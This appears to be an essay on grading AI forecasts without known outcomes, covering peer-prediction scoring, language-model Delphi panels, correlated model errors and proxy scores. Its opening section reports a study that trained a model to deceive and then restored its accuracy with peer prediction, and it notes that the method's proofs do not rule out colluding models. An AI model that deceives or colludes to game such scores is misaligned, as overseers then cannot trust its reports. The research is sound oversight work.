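Peer prediction scores an answer by its relation to other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models that write free-form answers. They give one model's answer to a second model, called the expert, and measure how much it helps the expert predict a third model's answer. If the expert gives the third model's answer a probability of 20% before reading the first model's answer and 50% afterwards, the first model scores ln(0.5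 / 0.2) = 0.92. An answer that contains no useful information scores about zero.

The reasoning is that someone who understands a problem can often guess others' mistakes, while someone who doesn't understand it can't guess the right answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same expectations about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium that rewards them at least as much as any other. If their expectations differ, the result still holds approximately, provided the pool of models is large and varied enough.

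Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it with peer-prediction scores from an expert model about a sixtieth its size. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. A model asked to judge answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times larger than it, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times.

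These results come from questions with known answers in 85 subjects, including mathematics and law. Some models know the answers to such questions, and their answers help predict the others'. When models forecast the 2060 population, one model's honest answer may help predict the others' only because they all rely on the same United Nations projection. The proofs also cover only models that deceive alone, so they don't rule out collusion. Peer prediction can therefore give models a reason to report what they believe, but an honest report of a shared mistake will still score well.

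### Panels of models against panels of experts

Models can also be compared with human experts instead of with one another. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their answers. *Scalable Delphi* replaces the experts with five copies of a language model, each with a different professional role, and has another copy write the summary. The study repeated three exercises that human experts had already done.

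One exercise was a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets in Greenland and Antarctica will raise sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The table gives the median answers for a scenario in which warming reaches 5°C, relative to sea level in 2000 to 2010. The last two figures for 2300 are approximate because they come from ratios the study reports.

| Year | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel | Human experts |
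|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | about 65 mm | about 65 mm | 120 mm |
| 2300 | 1,178 mm | about 3,100 mm | about 2,400 mm |

In millimetres, the models are much closer to the experts for 2050 than for 2300, but GPT-5.1's median is about half the experts' in both years. The models' agreement with each other changes more. For 2050, the two panels gave almost the same answer, far below the experts'. For 2300, one panel's answer was 2.6 times the other's. A tester who saw only the models' 2050 forecasts would have found no sign that they disagreed with specialists.

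All three panels' 90% ranges widened for later dates and greater warming, and stretched further above the median than below it. The models' ranges therefore pass the basic check that uncertainty should grow with distance, but they may still be too narrow. When the same kind of panel estimated test scores of AI systems in cybersecurity, the panelists' ranges contained the true score between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the test. (The panelists described these as plausible ranges and didn't attach a probability to them.)

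The experts aren't a perfect standard either. Those in the 2019 study answered before some later measurements were made. When the researchers gave these measurements to the GPT-5.1 panel, its medians fell by 11% to 28%, including from 1,178 to 941 mm for 2300, and moved further from the experts'. We can't tell whether the experts would have made the same change, or whether the new figure is better.

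In a second exercise, two panels of human experts had estimated the chance that an AI model of a given ability would help someone successfully develop malware. The human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel was within 5.0 points of one of them, and the Claude panel within 12.8. Either model panel could look good or bad depending on which experts the tester compared it with.

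The third exercise was about ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment. The models' probabilities were generally close to the experts', but their answers to open-ended numerical questions sometimes weren't. For the number of criminal groups that would be active if they had access to very capable AI, the median estimate was 30 from the experts, 27 from GPT-5.1 and 175 from Claude.

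### When the forecasters are wrong together

The ransomware exercise also shows that a group can lead its one correct member into a mistake. The panelists had to estimate the average ransom among victims who pay. Their briefing put that average at $550,000 and said that 30% of victims pay. Four of Claude's five panelists multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, while the fifth read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After reading the summary, the fifth panelist cut its estimate to $275,000, noting that it had been "an outlier on the high side". When the researchers made the question clearer, all five started within 6% of $550,000.

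A proxy score would have penalized the fifth panelist in the same way. Suppose nine models give an event a 70% chance, one gives it 30%, and the true probability is 30%. Combining the nine models' forecasts in log-odds with a multiplier of 1.5 gives 78%, so the lone model's proxy score is 0.23, while each of the others scores less than 0.001 (lower is better). Yet the lone model has the better expected Brier score, 0.21 compared with 0.37 for each of the others.

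We can work out in general how much a shared mistake distorts the score. Let *d* be a forecaster's error, the gap between the forecast and the right probability, and let *e* be the error of the combined forecast. The proxy score is (*d* − *e*)², and its average over many questions is

average of *d*² + average of *e*² − 2 × average of *de*.

The tester wants to measure the first term. The second is nearly the same for every forecaster, so it hardly affects the ranking. The third improves the scores of forecasters whose errors match those of the combined forecast. Suppose the combined forecast has a typical error of 12 points. A forecaster with a typical error of 10 points, unrelated to the combined forecast's, gets an average proxy score of 0.024, where lower is better. A less accurate forecaster, with a typical error of 15 points that correlates at 0.8 with the combined forecast's, gets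 0.008, which is three times better.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The errors, measured as forecast minus outcome, had an average correlation of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

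That reads too much into the number, because every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. If two people answered 50% to everything, their errors would have a correlation of 1. The human crowd's Brier score on these questions was 0.084, and the variance of the models' errors was about 0.16. If 0.084 of that variance was unavoidable uncertainty about the outcomes, the models' errors would have a correlation of about 0.5 even if their mistakes were otherwise unrelated. The rest of the correlation may come from shared beliefs or from a shared lack of information, since the models had only the question and some background while the crowd could follow the news.

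All three models leaned towards "yes", which is better evidence of a common mistake. On average, GPT-4o's forecasts were too high by 12 points, Claude's by 7 and Gemini's by 14. A simple average of the three would be about 11 points too high, so a proxy score based on it would favour other models with the same lean. These models are now several generations old, but newer ones may have similar problems. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) point to a common stage of training, in which models learn to give the answers that people prefer, as a cause of similar behaviour among models that trade in prediction markets.

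### How far the remedies reach

The simplest remedy is to make the forecasters more varied. In the ransomware exercise, giving the same model different professional roles changed its first answers by 2.4 percentage points on average, while giving the same role to a different model changed them by 4.8. After discussion, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Assigning several expert roles to one model therefore adds little variety, so a tester should combine forecasts from several companies' models, using the answers they gave before any discussion.

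Adding people should help too, but perhaps less than one would hope. Spiro compared how much models and the Metaculus crowd overestimated the likelihood of events in five subjects. Before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns had a 0.87 correlation, which suggests that models learned some of their biases from human writing. With only five subjects, this figure is very uncertain (p = 0.053). Adding people would also help less if they consult models before they forecast. Spiro found no clear sign of this on Metaculus, though the test would probably have missed a small effect.

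Bayesian truth serum, which Liu and Chen credit with starting this line of research, can also reward people who are right when most others are wrong. It asks each person for their own answer and a prediction of what others will say, then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of a panel expects the world's population to peak before 2050, but panelists predicted on average that only 15% would say so. The early peak is then "surprisingly popular", which may mean that the minority knows something the others don't. The method works when those who know the answer also know that most people don't. It is less promising for questions about 2060, where the minority may just have a different opinion.

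Testers can also check a proxy score against outcomes where they exist, as Hege and Kutyniok did. Other forecasts can also add information that outcomes alone don't provide. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to correct other models' forecasts. It was better at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't when it learned from both human crowds' forecasts and outcomes than when it learned from outcomes alone. But the questions in that test had resolved by January 2026. If every model expects births in Africa to fall too slowly, a proxy score can pass every test on such near-term questions and still be a poor measure of forecasts about 2060.

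Waiting a few years can make the grading forecasts somewhat more independent of the ones being graded. A tester could save today's forecasts for 2060 and grade them in 2031 against a new panel's, much as a self-resolving market grades early traders against the last trader. The new panel would know five more years of births and deaths, so it could expose mistakes that today's forecasters all make. The grade would still depend on how accurate the new panel's beliefs are about the following three decades.

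Until then, a poor proxy score is best treated as a reason to look more closely. Suppose ten models give a 55% chance of more than ten billion people in 2060, and an eleventh gives 35%. Against the ten models' extremized forecast of 57%, the eleventh gets a proxy score of 0.05 and the others get less than 0.001. The user can look in the eleventh model's reasoning for facts missing from the others' reasoning, such as a new survey of births in Nigeria, and run the ten again with those facts added. If they move towards 35%, the eleventh model's poor score came from information the ten lacked. If they stay at 55%, the models disagree about what the facts mean for births in the 2040s, and counting the models on each side won't settle that disagreement.
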